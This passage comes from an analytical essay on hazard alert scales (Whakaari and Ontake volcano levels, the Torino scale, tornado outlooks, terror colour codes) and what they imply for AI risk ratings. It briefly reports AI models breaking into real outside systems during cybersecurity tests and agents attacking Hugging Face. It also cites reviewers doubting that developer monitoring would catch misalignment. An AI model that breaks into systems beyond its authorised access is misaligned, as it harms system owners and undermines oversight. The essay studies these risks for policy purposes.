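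At least some of the visitors had heard the alert level. SBS's *'Astonishing failures'* reports that Annie Lu, an Australian tourist who suffered severe burns, testified that the tour organisers "mentioned level two but said it was nothing to worry about". She could learn from the number that scientists had noticed something, but not how likely an eruption was in the next few hours or what it would do to people standing in the crater.

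Somebody had to judge what the alert level meant for tours, and the courts later had to decide whose job that was. New Zealand's workplace safety regulator, WorkSafe, prosecuted the company that granted the tour licences. The District Court of New Zealand's *WorkSafe v Whakaari Management Limited* (2023) lists what WorkSafe said the company should have done: ensured that somebody made an adequate risk assessment of the tours, consulted GNS Science, and reviewed the known hazards whenever the level changed or a new bulletin came out. On this view, a change of level is a reason to reassess the danger, but the level does not determine whether a tour should go ahead.

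The District Court convicted Whakaari Management Ltd, fined it just over NZ$1 million and ordered it to pay NZ$4.8 million to victims, according to BBC's *Volcano owners' conviction over deadly eruption thrown out*. In February 2025 the High Court quashed the conviction in *Whakaari Management Ltd v WorkSafe New Zealand* (Moore, 2025). According to RNZ, Moore held that the company only owned the land and did not manage or control the place where the tours happened, and that the tour operators and others, including GNS Science, had taken a leading role in allowing visits.

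The judge also thought it was not unreasonable for the company to rely on tour operators, emergency managers and scientific agencies to assess the risks, as Sky News' *New Zealand volcano owners' conviction over deadly eruption overturned* (2025) reported. He did not rule that level 2 made the tours safe, and the convictions of six other organisations stood. According to Akoorie, he noted that if the company had been obliged to get a risk assessment from GNS Science, it would have understood that the risk of an eruption was growing. The alert level alone did not show the owner this.

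Each party could say that another was responsible. The scientists described the volcano, the guides ran the tours and the owner relied on both. New Zealand has since begun requiring adventure tourism operators to take all reasonable steps to tell customers about serious risks. This helps customers who can judge the danger, but it does not establish who should close the island.

### When the owner does the rating

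GNS Science set the alert level for Whakaari but did not sell tours of the volcano, whereas an AI developer builds the model, tests it, declares which thresholds it has crossed, and earns money from releasing it. Even a well-intentioned developer can miss a danger, as an observatory can.

The tests used to rate an AI model's risk may be too weak to measure its abilities. In June 2026, before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved before, and METR's tasks could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on past trends and extra information from Anthropic. A label like Alaska's "unassigned" would be useful here, because it would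 distinguish models that have not been tested well enough to rate from models found to be below the threshold.

Developers can also miss incidents that have already happened. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems. The search missed some records. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, an outside reviewer that had not yet read the records. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

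*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that report, points out that Anthropic had overlooked a gap in its automatic filters for eleven months. As a result, Anthropic judged the risk from known chemical and biological weapons to be higher than before, though still "low".

METR reviewed the same report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, with the report's "low" rating for the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, mainly because they judged that the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train good behaviour, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

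They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think. Similarly, when a volcano has too few seismometers, a quiet reading is only weak evidence that the volcano is quiet. The reasons behind a rating also matter, because a "low" that depends mostly on what a model cannot do may stop being true with the next model, even if every safeguard stays in place.

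The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have removed passages or blocked publication. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say its comments led to small changes but altered none of their conclusions. Still, readers have less reason to trust a favourable review when the company could have blocked an unfavourable one.

Anthropic has since relaxed its control over outside review. In mid-October it announced that six METR staff were getting nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors, and that it would have no veto over their published analysis. These details come from a Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic could still remove non-public information from METR's November review, but METR could disclose the removal and whether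 the missing material affected its findings.

Even an accurate rating can mislead if people take it as permission. The guides on Whakaari treated level 2 as nothing to worry about. Hikers died on Mount Ontake in 2014 while Japan's lowest alert level was in force, and Japan then reworded that level. With AI, the misreading is partly built into the rules, because a model below a threshold is exempt from the safeguards that the threshold requires. A hospital or bank also learns nothing about its own use of a model from OpenAI's rating it below High. It should review its own risks when there is a new model or a changed rating, as WorkSafe argued that Whakaari's owner should have done.

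Papale's division of labour is more urgent for AI than for volcanoes, because the developer currently estimates the danger, chooses the threshold and bears only part of the loss. Suppose that delaying a model would cost $100 million and that releasing it might cause a $100 billion disaster. By Marzocchi and Woo's rule, a 0.1% chance of disaster justifies the delay. But if the developer would go bankrupt after paying $5 billion and considers only its own losses, it will delay only if the chance is at least 2%. In this hypothetical case, the developer would accept 20 times as much risk as the public should, even if it were rational and estimated the danger honestly.

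Independent evaluators should therefore publish their own estimate of the risk, and a public authority should decide how much is acceptable. Both are hard to arrange, because few people outside the companies have the skills or the access, and governments move slowly. The developer also has to be able to act at once when its test results are alarming. In New Zealand, scientists normally vote on a volcano's alert level, but when an eruption has begun, the duty officer can change it alone. A developer should likewise be free to stop a release on its own, but releasing a dangerous model should require the agreement of someone who does not profit from it.

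## Which words and colours make a level understood?

The tourists on Whakaari who heard "level two" had to guess what it meant for them. A word or colour beside the number can help or mislead people, depending on how well it is chosen. Astronomers have had to remove a word that frightened people, and Japan's volcanologists have had to remove one that made a mountain sound safe.

### Less alarm about asteroids

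In 2005 astronomers announced new wording for the Torino scale but kept its numbers, colours and calculations, so no asteroid's rating changed. Critics had complained that the scale was scaring people, "the opposite of what was intended", as its inventor Richard Binzel acknowledged in MIT News' *Revised asteroid scale aids understanding of impact risk*.

The original text described levels 2 to 4, the yellow zone, as "meriting concern". The new text describes them as "meriting attention by astronomers", and adds that further observations will probably return the rating to 0.

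The original description of Level 1, "events meriting careful monitoring", also caused trouble. Astronomers understood it to mean that the odds were not quite zero and that somebody should keep tracking the object. Binzel, who had written the first version as much for astronomers as for the public, told The Planetary Society that the public took it to mean scientists were trying "to find out if we're going to die". Level 1 is now "a routine discovery" that poses "no unusual level of danger".

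Mulligan and Chapman had made a similar point before the revision, remarking that nobody expects the public to "carefully monitor" an asteroid. They complained that critics of the scale had focused on its technical weaknesses and neglected whether it informed people satisfactorily. They saw a better model in the American Red Cross's list of what individuals, families, neighbourhoods, schools and businesses should do at each level of the US terrorism alert. They suggested similar guidance on asteroids for astronomers, officials and the public.

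The revision only partly met this criticism. Readers can now learn when an asteroid deserves their attention, but not what to do about it. The reports by MIT News and The Planetary Society describe about a year of consultation among astronomers, and neither mentions testing the new wording on anyone else. The Los Angeles Times' *Asteroid Danger Scale Revised to Be Less Alarming* presented the change as an effort to calm people. The new text is also more accurate, since nearly every asteroid that gets a rating returns to 0.

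NASA still publishes the table with level 1 under the heading "Normal". Japan used that word for its lowest volcano level until 2015.

### Less reassurance about volcanoes

Mount Ontake, in central Japan, erupted just before noon on Saturday 27 September 2014. The weather was fine, it was the season for autumn leaves, and many hikers were having lunch near the summit. The eruption left 63 people dead or missing.

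The Japan Meteorological Agency had rated the volcano level 1, the lowest of five, with the keyword 平常 ("normal"). Small earthquakes had increased under the summit on 10 and 11 September, and the agency had published bulletins about them. But the activity then eased, so the agency did not raise the level, and the bulletins led to no precautions. Instruments detected tremors about ten minutes before the eruption, too late to warn the hikers.

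Japan's Coordinating Committee for Prediction of Volcanic Eruption, which advises the government, set up a panel to review public information about volcanoes. The committee's *火山情報の提供に関する報告* (2015) lists two mayors, a tourism association, a mountaineering association and two broadcasters as members, as well as scientists. This gave people who had to use the levels a say, which was an improvement on consulting only astronomers.

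On the panel's advice, the Japan Meteorological Agency changed the level 1 keyword on 18 May 2015 from "normal" to 活火山であることに留意, "keep in mind that this is an active volcano". The agency's *御嶽山の噴火災害を踏まえた火山情報の見直しについて* (2015) explains that the change was meant to make people properly understand that a level 1 volcano is active. Its *週間火山概況（平成27年５月15日～５月21日）* (2015) lists 21 volcanoes, including Mount Fuji, with the new keyword. All 21 had been labelled "normal" a week earlier.

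Nobody can know how many hikers would have stayed away from Ontake if the label had been different. It will also be hard to tell whether the new label saves lives, because in the same year the agency began marking special bulletins more clearly and sending immediate notices when an eruption starts.

Still, the old word, "Normal", was a poor choice for hikers. It is harmless on a list of asteroids because readers can't increase their risk by approaching one, but a hiker who reads it at the foot of a volcano may decide to climb to the crater.

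Japan's full table deals with this by giving separate advice to residents and climbers. In the version that Semboku City prints for its local volcano, residents can live as usual at level 1. Climbers usually face no restrictions either, but the authorities may close the crater, where a burst of ash could kill them. When the Japan Meteorological Agency lowered Ontake from level 2 to 1 in May 2025, it warned of sudden ash emissions in one crater and advised climbers to bring helmets (*御嶽山の噴火警戒レベルを１へ引下げ*, 2025), advice that is far more useful than the keyword.

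The label's meaning has shifted in English. The Japan Times (2015) translated the new phrase as "be mindful that the volcano is potentially active". The agency's English table, which the travel site MATCHA quotes, has "Potential for increased activity", and Jiji Press' *Volcanic Alert for Mount Aso in Kumamoto Raised to Level 3* (2026) explains level 1 in nearly the same words. The Japanese phrase is a reminder that the mountain is a potentially active volcano, but a foreign visitor could easily take "Potential for increased activity" as a forecast that the volcano is about to become more active.

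### Five words for thunderstorms

The most thorough experiments on the wording of hazard levels concern American thunderstorm forecasts. The Storm Prediction Center, part of the National Weather Service, publishes a daily map of where tornadoes, hail and damaging winds are likely. For decades the map had three levels: slight, moderate and high. Greg Carbin of the centre admitted to Insurance Journal in 2014 that "you can have killer storms in a slight risk".

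In 2014 the centre expanded the scale to five levels: marginal, slight, enhanced, moderate and high. Emergency managers had wanted finer distinctions at the lower end, but they used "moderate" and "high" to trigger their plans and did not want those levels to change. So the centre added "marginal" at the bottom and planned to call the upper part of the old slight category "enhanced slight". It then shortened this to "enhanced", which no longer showed that the level was only a step above slight.

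Ernst, Ripberger and colleagues, in *Colorful Language*, asked 3,006 American adults in 2019 to put the five words in order of risk. Only 6.8% chose the official order, compared with the 0.8% expected from random guessing among the 120 possible orders. The most common answer, from 16.8%, was slight, marginal, moderate, enhanced, high. The official order puts marginal below slight and enhanced below moderate. A person interviewed by other researchers explained that "moderate sounds middle of the road".

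The test was hard. Participants did not see the map, on which the levels form rings around the most dangerous area. They also had no "don't know" option, and if they skipped the question, the computer recorded the random order in which it had displayed the words. But carelessness can't explain why so many people made the same two swaps.

The estimated chance of a correct answer rose from 6% for people with the lowest scores on a short maths test to 16% for those with the highest. People who write labels for a living would probably score near the top, so they may find an order obvious when most readers would not.

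### Adding numbers

Krocak, Ripberger and colleagues, in *Exploring the Differences in SPC Convective Outlook Interpretation*, tested some remedies on 3,000 adults in 2020. Each participant imagined getting a tornado forecast at 8 a.m. on a Saturday and rated their concern from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of 15 phrases, with about 200 people per phrase. The table gives the median ratings for the three middle levels.

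| Wording of the forecast | Second level | Third level | Fourth level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word only (slight, enhanced, moderate) | 50 | about 65 | 50 |
| Number only ("level 2 of 5" and so on) | 50 | 60 | 80 |
| Percentage only (5%, 15%, 30%) | 20 | 37.5 | 50 |
| Word and number | 50 | 75 | 55 |
| Word and percentage | 20 | 50 | 45 |

When people saw only the words, they worried less about the fourth level than the third. People's worry rose with the level when they saw numbers or percentages, but only if the words were left out. People who read "a moderate risk (level 4 of 5)" mostly responded to "moderate". Adding a number to a misleading word is therefore a weak remedy, although it would be the easiest for officials to adopt.

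The experiment can't show how worried people should be. The median ratings for "level 3 of 5" and "level 4 of 5" were 60 and 80, exactly three fifths and four fifths of the scale, so some participants may have just converted one number into another. Percentages drew much lower ratings, perhaps because people imagine higher odds when they aren't given a percentage. In the 2019 survey, people who read "slight risk" put the chance of a tornado at about 25% on average, while forecasters use the term to mean 5%.

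A 5% chance of a tornado within 25 miles is high for a single day, but the chance of a tornado hitting a particular house is far smaller. A concern rating of 20 may suit someone planning a picnic, but a campsite manager should probably worry more.

### Adding colours

The centre's colours run from green through yellow, orange and red to magenta. Most people agree about the first few, but many think red means a higher risk than magenta. In Ernst's survey, only 11.7% of respondents put the colours in the official order, and the largest group ranked red highest.

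Williams, Grundstein and So (2022), in *An Examination of the SPC's Convective Outlook Products and Risk Category System*, gave the same kind of task to 1,091 students at the University of Georgia. The students did much better with colours than with words:

- Words alone: 3.3% chose the official order.
- Colours alone: 44.6%.
- Words and colours together: 42.5%.

Students did no better with words and colours combined than with colours alone. Williams and colleagues concluded that colour makes the words easier to understand, but a simpler explanation is that students sorted the colours and ignored the words. They also sorted the combined set last, after practising on the other two. *The National Weather Service Storm Prediction Center's Convective Outlook* (Krocak, Ernst and colleagues, 2021) reviews nine studies and finds mixed evidence on combining words and colours.

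Colour helps people who see the map, but not those who hear "a moderate risk" on the radio. Some of the people Williams's team interviewed also took the colours as a sign of how violent the storms would be, although the categories are based mainly on how likely storms are. For *The effect of modifying the Storm Prediction Center Convective Outlook scale*, Reed (2024) surveyed 1,409 American adults and found that they perceived more risk from the same forecast when the map's colours changed gradually instead of in steps.

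The same colour means different things on different scales. Red marks the second-highest level for thunderstorms, a certain collision on the Torino scale, and a major ash eruption in the aviation code. Orange is the middle level for thunderstorms, but on the Torino scale it covers serious threats of regional or global damage.

### Better words, and their limits

A different set of five words might not have helped the centre. Williams and colleagues asked about 1,040 adults to rate 13 common risk words, including "minimal", "considerable", "extreme" and "catastrophic". The ratings fell into only three groups, roughly low, medium and high. The researchers doubted that anyone could find five words that clearly express five levels, and suggested numbers as a promising alternative.

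Results from an experiment with Spanish labels are more encouraging. The centre had translated its categories as *mínimo, leve, elevado, moderado, alto*, which had much the same fault as the English. A linguistics class at Pennsylvania State University proposed *mínimo, bajo, moderado, alto, extremo* (minimal, low, moderate, high, extreme), choosing words that speakers of different dialects would understand in the same way. For *Assessing Public Interpretation of Original and Linguist-Suggested SPC Risk Categories in Spanish*, Bitterman, Krocak and colleagues showed one of the two sets to each of 1,050 Spanish speakers in the United States. Most people who saw the linguists' words put them in the intended order, and the centre adopted them.

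This result is consistent with the one about 13 words, because people can sort *alto* and *extremo* correctly side by side even if each word alone would give much the same impression. A forecast normally includes only one word, so the ordering test is easier than real life in that respect. The survey also had few participants who spoke no English, the people who most need a good translation.

An awkward side effect of the new translation is that similar words refer to different levels in English and Spanish. "Moderate" is the fourth level in English, but *moderado* is the third in Spanish, and "high" is the fifth level, but *alto* is the fourth. Members of a bilingual household could therefore hear similar words for different levels of danger.

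The Storm Prediction Center kept all five of its English risk words when it revamped its outlook in March 2026, and added "Conditional Intensity Groups" to describe how strong the storms could be, as FOX Weather's *NOAA's Storm Prediction Center debuts revamp to severe weather outlooks this season* (2026) reported.

One reason to keep a flawed label is that people may learn what it means. Binzel hoped that the Torino scale would become as familiar as earthquake magnitudes, and Mulligan and Chapman thought Californians understood magnitudes well because they had felt the earthquakes. But people can learn from experience only if a level comes up often. Some parts of the United States have never had a "high" thunderstorm risk, and only two asteroids have reached Torino 3 or above. People depend more on the ordinary meaning of a label when its level is rarer.

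### Labels that change in the retelling

Scientists also can't control how other people repeat their labels. Before Bitterman's study, some Spanish-language television stations had invented their own names for the thunderstorm levels, and one had moved *elevado* from the third level to the highest.

Live Science's *'Potentially hazardous' asteroid 2024 YR4 was Earth's first real-life planetary defense test* used different words and colours from the official Torino scale. It listed level 3, the asteroid's peak rating, as "Orange" and "Concerning", although level 3 is officially yellow and merits attention by astronomers. It also coloured level 4 orange and called it "Threatening", a heading that officially starts at level 5, and coloured levels 5 to 7 red instead of orange.

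This is one article, and Borzych found that most coverage of the asteroid was accurate. But "concerning" is very close to the wording that astronomers had removed 20 years earlier. The official phrase, "meriting attention by astronomers", is accurate, but it is too long and clumsy for a headline and seems to be about astronomers rather than readers. A journalist who needs one word for a level will replace a phrase like that with a word of their own.

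### "High", "Critical" and "ASL-3"

Developers and legislators wrote most AI risk labels for people who have to act on them, such as OpenAI's safety staff, Anthropic's engineers and companies subject to the European Union's AI Act. These readers have the full definitions, so the choice of word hardly matters to them.

The thunderstorm outlook also began as a product for government specialists and later reached the public through television and social media. AI ratings now appear in the news too, where their labels are easy to misunderstand.

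More than 60% of the people in Ernst's survey put "high" at the top of the scale, but on OpenAI's scale it is the lower of two grades. A model below "high" has no grade, and a customer may take that to mean "normal", much as hikers could at Ontake.

Software companies already use "**Critical**" for their most dangerous security flaws, which administrators know to fix at once. So an administrator who reads that OpenAI's Astra is "Critical for cybersecurity" may look for a patch to Astra, although the rating concerns attacks on other software.

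**ASL-3** is an abbreviation with no everyday meaning to mislead people, but it gives them little help. The successful labels in Krocak's experiment had the form "level 3 of 5". "ASL-3" omits the total number of levels, so a newcomer can't tell whether 3 is near the top. They also can't tell that the number rates the safeguards, not the model.

Many readers know the phrase "systemic risk" from banking, where it means that one failure could bring down the whole system. In the AI Act it is only the name of a legal class, and a school or small business can't work out from it whether to use the model differently.

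Anthropic's ratings of misalignment risk use plainer words, but many people would probably hear little difference in the change from "very low" to "low". Both were among the 13 phrases that Williams and colleagues tested, and the ratings of those phrases formed only three groups.

Developers could keep these terms for internal use and add a sentence for each outside group, as Japan does for residents and climbers. If a model is rated Critical for cybersecurity, they might advise companies that maintain software to set shorter deadlines for fixing serious flaws. Developers might tell ordinary users that the rating concerns attacks on computer systems and does not mean the chatbot's answers are unsafe.

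Developers should also test the words before announcing them. A survey like Krocak's would be enough, with a few hundred people seeing each version of a label. Participants could say whether they think a higher grade exists, whether they think the rating takes safeguards into account, and what they would do next. Developers should decide beforehand what result would count as a failure. For example, if most people who read "High" believe it is the top grade, OpenAI should choose another word or print "the lower of two grades" beside it.

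## Do repeated alarms or low ratings make people careless?

Even people who understand a warning may ignore it. The *cry-wolf effect* is a weaker response to warnings after earlier false alarms. For example, someone who has taken shelter from four tornadoes that never came may ignore the fifth warning. *Habituation* can happen without false alarms. Travellers who hear the same threat level at every airport for years may stop noticing it. A low rating can also give *false comfort* to people who take "category 1" or "low" to mean that they are safe.

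An agency that fears crying wolf will warn less often, while one that fears giving false comfort will warn more often, so the size of each effect matters. Researchers have measured the cry-wolf effect far more carefully than habituation or false comfort.

### Tornado warnings and casualties

About three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, meaning nobody confirms a tornado in the warned area during the warned period. Forecasters call this share the *false-alarm ratio*.

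The false-alarm ratio varies across the country, and Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used that variation to look for a cry-wolf effect. They modeled deaths and injuries in tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, allowing for other influences such as the tornado's strength and the length of advance warning. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio, roughly a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

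These effects are large, but the evidence is indirect because casualty records don't show how people responded to warnings. Some factor missing from the model may explain why areas with more false alarms had more deaths.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, came closer to observing behaviour by asking people within a month of severe weather what they had done. People in counties with a higher false-alarm ratio were less likely to have protected themselves. The researchers estimated that an extra ten percentage points on the ratio lowered the odds of taking any action by about 18%, but urged "significant caution" about this result until further research confirmed it. They also found that the same people had little idea how common false alarms were. On a scale of 1 to 10, 65% rated their frequency 1 or 2, although more than half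 of the warnings in most areas were false.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect in four online surveys of 4,162 adults in the southeastern states. Respondents put the false-alarm ratio at 39% on average, while the true average for their counties was about 87%. Their guesses did not correlate with the true figures. Neither the true ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people had taken action. Those who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted.

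The respondents also said they felt relief and gratitude after a false alarm, and they were no angrier than during the warning. About 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen next time, and 38% said they would second-guess the next warning. People don't always do what they say they would in a survey, but these answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that each false alarm reduces the public's goodwill.

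### Why the studies disagree

People cannot react directly to a false alarm ratio they don't know. The National Weather Service has no routine way of telling the public that a warning was false, and Trainor and colleagues note that it doesn't actively publicise the yearly ratios. A family that hears hail on the roof may well think a tornado warning was right, though it officially counts as false because no tornado touched down. Some people think "false alarm" means a siren test, and about 2% of Trainor's sample denied that tornado warnings could be false alarms. People who trusted their local forecasters also thought false alarms were rarer.

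The true false-alarm ratio still predicted behaviour in Trainor's survey, which is puzzling. People may pick up their neighbours' habits without working out how often the alarms are false, or the counties may have differed in some other way.

Lim's surveys may have found no effect for statistical reasons. Counties averaged only about 13 tornado warnings over five years, so one confirmed tornado could change a county's false alarm ratio substantially. About 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. When nearly everyone lives with a high ratio, a survey could easily miss a difference between people used to 40% false alarms and people used to 90%.

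The studies also measured different things: deaths, actions soon after a storm, and actions people remembered taking in an earlier tornado. Older research on hurricanes and floods mostly found no cry-wolf effect. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that both kinds of error reduced trust in the National Weather Service, and with it people's intention to respond to future warnings. An agency therefore can't protect its reputation just by warning less. The evidence suggests that the cry-wolf effect is real for tornadoes but less consistent than the fable implies.

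### An experiment with icy roads

Unlike surveys, laboratory experiments let researchers choose how many false alarms each person gets. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had participants look after a town's roads through 60 simulated winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 of play money, and failing to salt on a freezing night cost $5,000. A computer advised salting whenever the chance of frost reached a threshold that differed between groups.

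The table uses counts from *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014), the thesis that describes the experiment in full. The last column compares participants' choices with those of people who got no advice. A score of 1.00 means the advice had no influence, and a higher score means people followed it more.

| Chance of frost at which the computer advised salt | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | Freezes missed, out of 18 | Cost of always following the advice | Compliance score |
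|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | $56,000 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | $55,000 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | $60,000 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | $70,000 | 1.00 |

The best threshold was 20%, because salting cost a fifth of the penalty. Participants who were advised to salt at 10% followed the advice less and made worse decisions, as the cry-wolf effect predicts. Participants said they trusted the advice with the fewest false alarms the most, but it had no influence on their choices, probably because it missed 11 of the 18 freezes.

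Moving the threshold from 20% to 30% removed 11 false alarms but made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. In the 20% group, stating the chance of frost beside the advice raised the compliance score from 1.11 to 1.20 and led to better decisions.

According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, LeClerc and Joslyn considered the cry-wolf effect moderate and called false alarms a "subtle contributing factor" when people ignore weather warnings. That is a fair reading, but the experiment tested false-alarm ratios only from 53% to 68%, so it can't show what happens to people who live with a ratio of 87%. Participants also risked no more than a few dollars.

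When the danger was rare, stating its probability made people less likely to take a worthwhile precaution. In another of LeClerc's experiments, 286 participants could buy a special salt treatment against a plunge to 0°F (−18°C). Given the costs, the treatment was worth buying if the chance of the plunge was at least 17%. On the one night when the plunge was a serious possibility, different groups faced a chance of 10%, 17%, 24% or 31%. Overall, 55% of those who saw only the expected temperature bought the treatment, compared with 19% of those who also saw the probability. Even at a 31% chance, only 29% of people who saw the probability bought it.

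A third format gave the odds as a multiple of those on a typical winter night, such as six times greater. With this format, 70% chose to buy the treatment, but so did 41% of those facing a 10% chance, when it was not worth the money. A small percentage can therefore make people too relaxed about a rare disaster, while a comparison with normal conditions can make them too cautious.

### What a lower threshold costs

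Every warning system with an imperfect detector has to trade missed events against false alarms. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 thunderstorms produce a tornado. With a high warning threshold, forecasters catch 70% of the tornadoes and issue false alarms for 2% of the other storms. With a lower threshold, they catch 90% of the tornadoes but issue false alarms for 10% of the other storms.

| Result | High threshold | Lower threshold |
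|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes with a warning | 7 | 9 |
| Tornadoes missed | 3 | 1 |
| False alarms | about 20 | 99 |
| Share of warnings that are false | 74% | 92% |

Lowering the threshold catches two more tornadoes but adds 79 false alarms. This is worth it if a miss does more than about 40 times as much harm as a false alarm. The false-alarm ratio is high in both columns because harmless storms are much more common than tornadoes, so a high ratio doesn't prove that forecasters are incompetent.

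A cry-wolf effect would reduce the benefit of the extra warnings. If 90% of people take shelter under the high threshold, the seven warnings give as much protection as 6.3 warnings that everyone obeys. The nine warnings under the lower threshold would protect people less only if fewer than 70% took shelter, since 9 × 0.7 is also 6.3. The evidence on tornadoes gives little reason to expect such a steep fall, although nobody has measured it directly.

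The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that American forecasters had recently adopted "a higher threshold for warning", which made them more likely to miss a tornado and left residents less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit. But his paper with Sutter estimated that fewer false alarms and longer warning times had about equal benefits, and concluded that the Weather Service could not save lives by trading one kind of error for the other. A better detector could reduce both kinds of error.

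### The colour code that never reached green

The US government introduced a colour code for terrorist threats on 12 March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks. Its five levels were green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). The alert level started at yellow. Over the next two years, officials raised it to orange for the whole country five times, for a total of 93 days, around events such as the first anniversary of the attacks and the invasion of Iraq.

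After January 2004 the national level stayed at yellow, and officials raised the level only for particular sectors, such as public transport after the London bombings of July 2005. In August 2006 they raised flights from Britain to red for three days, the only time they used that colour. They then kept all aviation at orange until the government abandoned the code in 2011. "We've been 'orange' since 2006," Homeland Security Secretary Janet Napolitano said when she introduced its replacement, according to LAist. Officials never used green or blue.

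The Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security Advisory System* listed vague warnings and a lack of specific protective measures among the color code's problems. A shopkeeper in Nebraska could not learn from a nationwide orange alert what precautions to take.

In 2009 Napolitano had a task force review the system. Its co-chair, Fran Townsend, presented the findings, which are recorded in the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009). The task force found that the colour code had worked reasonably well for police and other emergency services but poorly as a way to communicate with the public. The members split evenly over whether to keep colours. They agreed that the government should name the region or industry under threat, tell people what to do, and report back to the public after an alert. Townsend also said that the level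 "goes up, but it doesn't necessarily have a system for going down", and the task force wanted it to be able to move in both directions (The Christian Science Monitor, *Terror probe*, 2009).

Officials have a reason to leave a threat level high. An official who lowers it a week before an attack will be blamed, while nobody is blamed for keeping it at orange for another month. The task force wanted to reverse this pressure. Its other co-chair, William Webster, said the burden should fall on whoever wanted to keep the level up.

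Even people close to the system lost track of the current alert level. At the same meeting, one council member said that New York, Washington and probably most other big cities had been in "a permanent orange" since the 2001 attacks. Webster replied that he thought most of the country was at yellow and only aviation was at orange.

Truthdig's *Terror Alerts Stuck on Yellow* quotes the task force's conclusion that the public's attitude was "indifference" at best. This was the opinion of security experts and officials, not a measurement of behaviour, so the colour code is a plausible but unproven example of habituation. A little supporting evidence comes from New Zealand, where some users of volcano bulletins told researchers that they skipped a bulletin if the alert level had not changed.

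Frequent changes can tire people too. In *Public perceptions of non-adherence to pandemic protection measures by self and others*, researchers asked people in the United Kingdom why they and others had broken COVID-19 rules. Many described a kind of "alert fatigue" and blamed it on constant announcements about changing rules.

The system that replaced the colour code has no permanent alert level. According to the City of Miramar's *DHS Discontinues Color-Coded Alert System*, the government issues a detailed alert when it learns of a specific or credible threat. Sacramento County's *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)* describes a "sunset provision", under which each alert expires on a set date unless the Secretary extends it. An alert therefore ends if officials do nothing, whereas the colour-coded level stayed up until they lowered it.

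Expiry dates have not ended standing warnings. In 2015 the department also began issuing bulletins about what it called the "continuing terror threat". A notice republished by Los Angeles World Airports shows that another bulletin followed the May 2017 one in November and was due to expire six months later. A series like that can become as familiar as a permanent orange alert, although someone must at least decide on each renewal and write a new explanation.

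OpenAI's first Critical rating, for Astra, was news, but if every later flagship model gets the same grade, customers will have as little reason to notice it as travellers had to notice an orange alert.

### Comfort from a low number

A low rating can do harm even without a false alarm. A researcher told the Florida public radio station WUSF that many coastal residents judge a hurricane mainly by its category and take the lower categories less seriously (*USF researchers turn to the public to improve hurricane evacuation messaging*). Her colleague Jennifer Collins had heard much the same in her own evacuation studies. In effect, these residents treat category 3 as the point where a hurricane becomes dangerous.

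Two deadly storms fit this pattern. LeClerc cites reports that 40% of residents ignored mandatory evacuation orders before Hurricane Ike, a category 2 at landfall, despite warnings of "certain death". About two thirds of residents in some of New York's most exposed areas stayed for Sandy, whose winds were category 1. People also stay because of money, pets or fear of looters, so these figures don't show how many relied on the category.

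Past luck can make people feel even safer. In a *near miss*, a hazard arrives but by chance does a person no harm. A woman whose house stayed dry in the last storm may conclude that she was lucky, or that the house is safe. In the 2025 hurricane scale experiment, Mol and colleagues expected people who had experienced near misses to be less willing to act.

Lim's surveys offer weak evidence that this matters more than distrust. When respondents explained why they had not acted on a tornado alert, 1,341 said they did not believe the storm was a threat and 868 said previous experience had indicated they were not in danger. Only 459 said they did not believe the alert was accurate. Respondents could choose several reasons, and "previous experience" may include false alarms as well as near misses.

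A few lucky escapes are weak evidence of safety. If each storm has a 10% chance of flooding a house, the house will stay dry through three storms 73% of the time. Suppose the owner initially thought it equally likely that the chance was 1% or 10%. After three dry storms, she should still think there is a 43% chance that the 10% figure is right.

People also read AI incidents in both ways. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test were running with safeguards deliberately removed, which some people will find reassuring. Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology took the incident as a warning, saying in ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) that vague instructions might next time lead a swarm of agents "to attack hospitals instead". Her reading is more useful to anyone running a hospital because it identifies what would have to be different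 for the next incident to do serious harm.

### The warnings of September 2026

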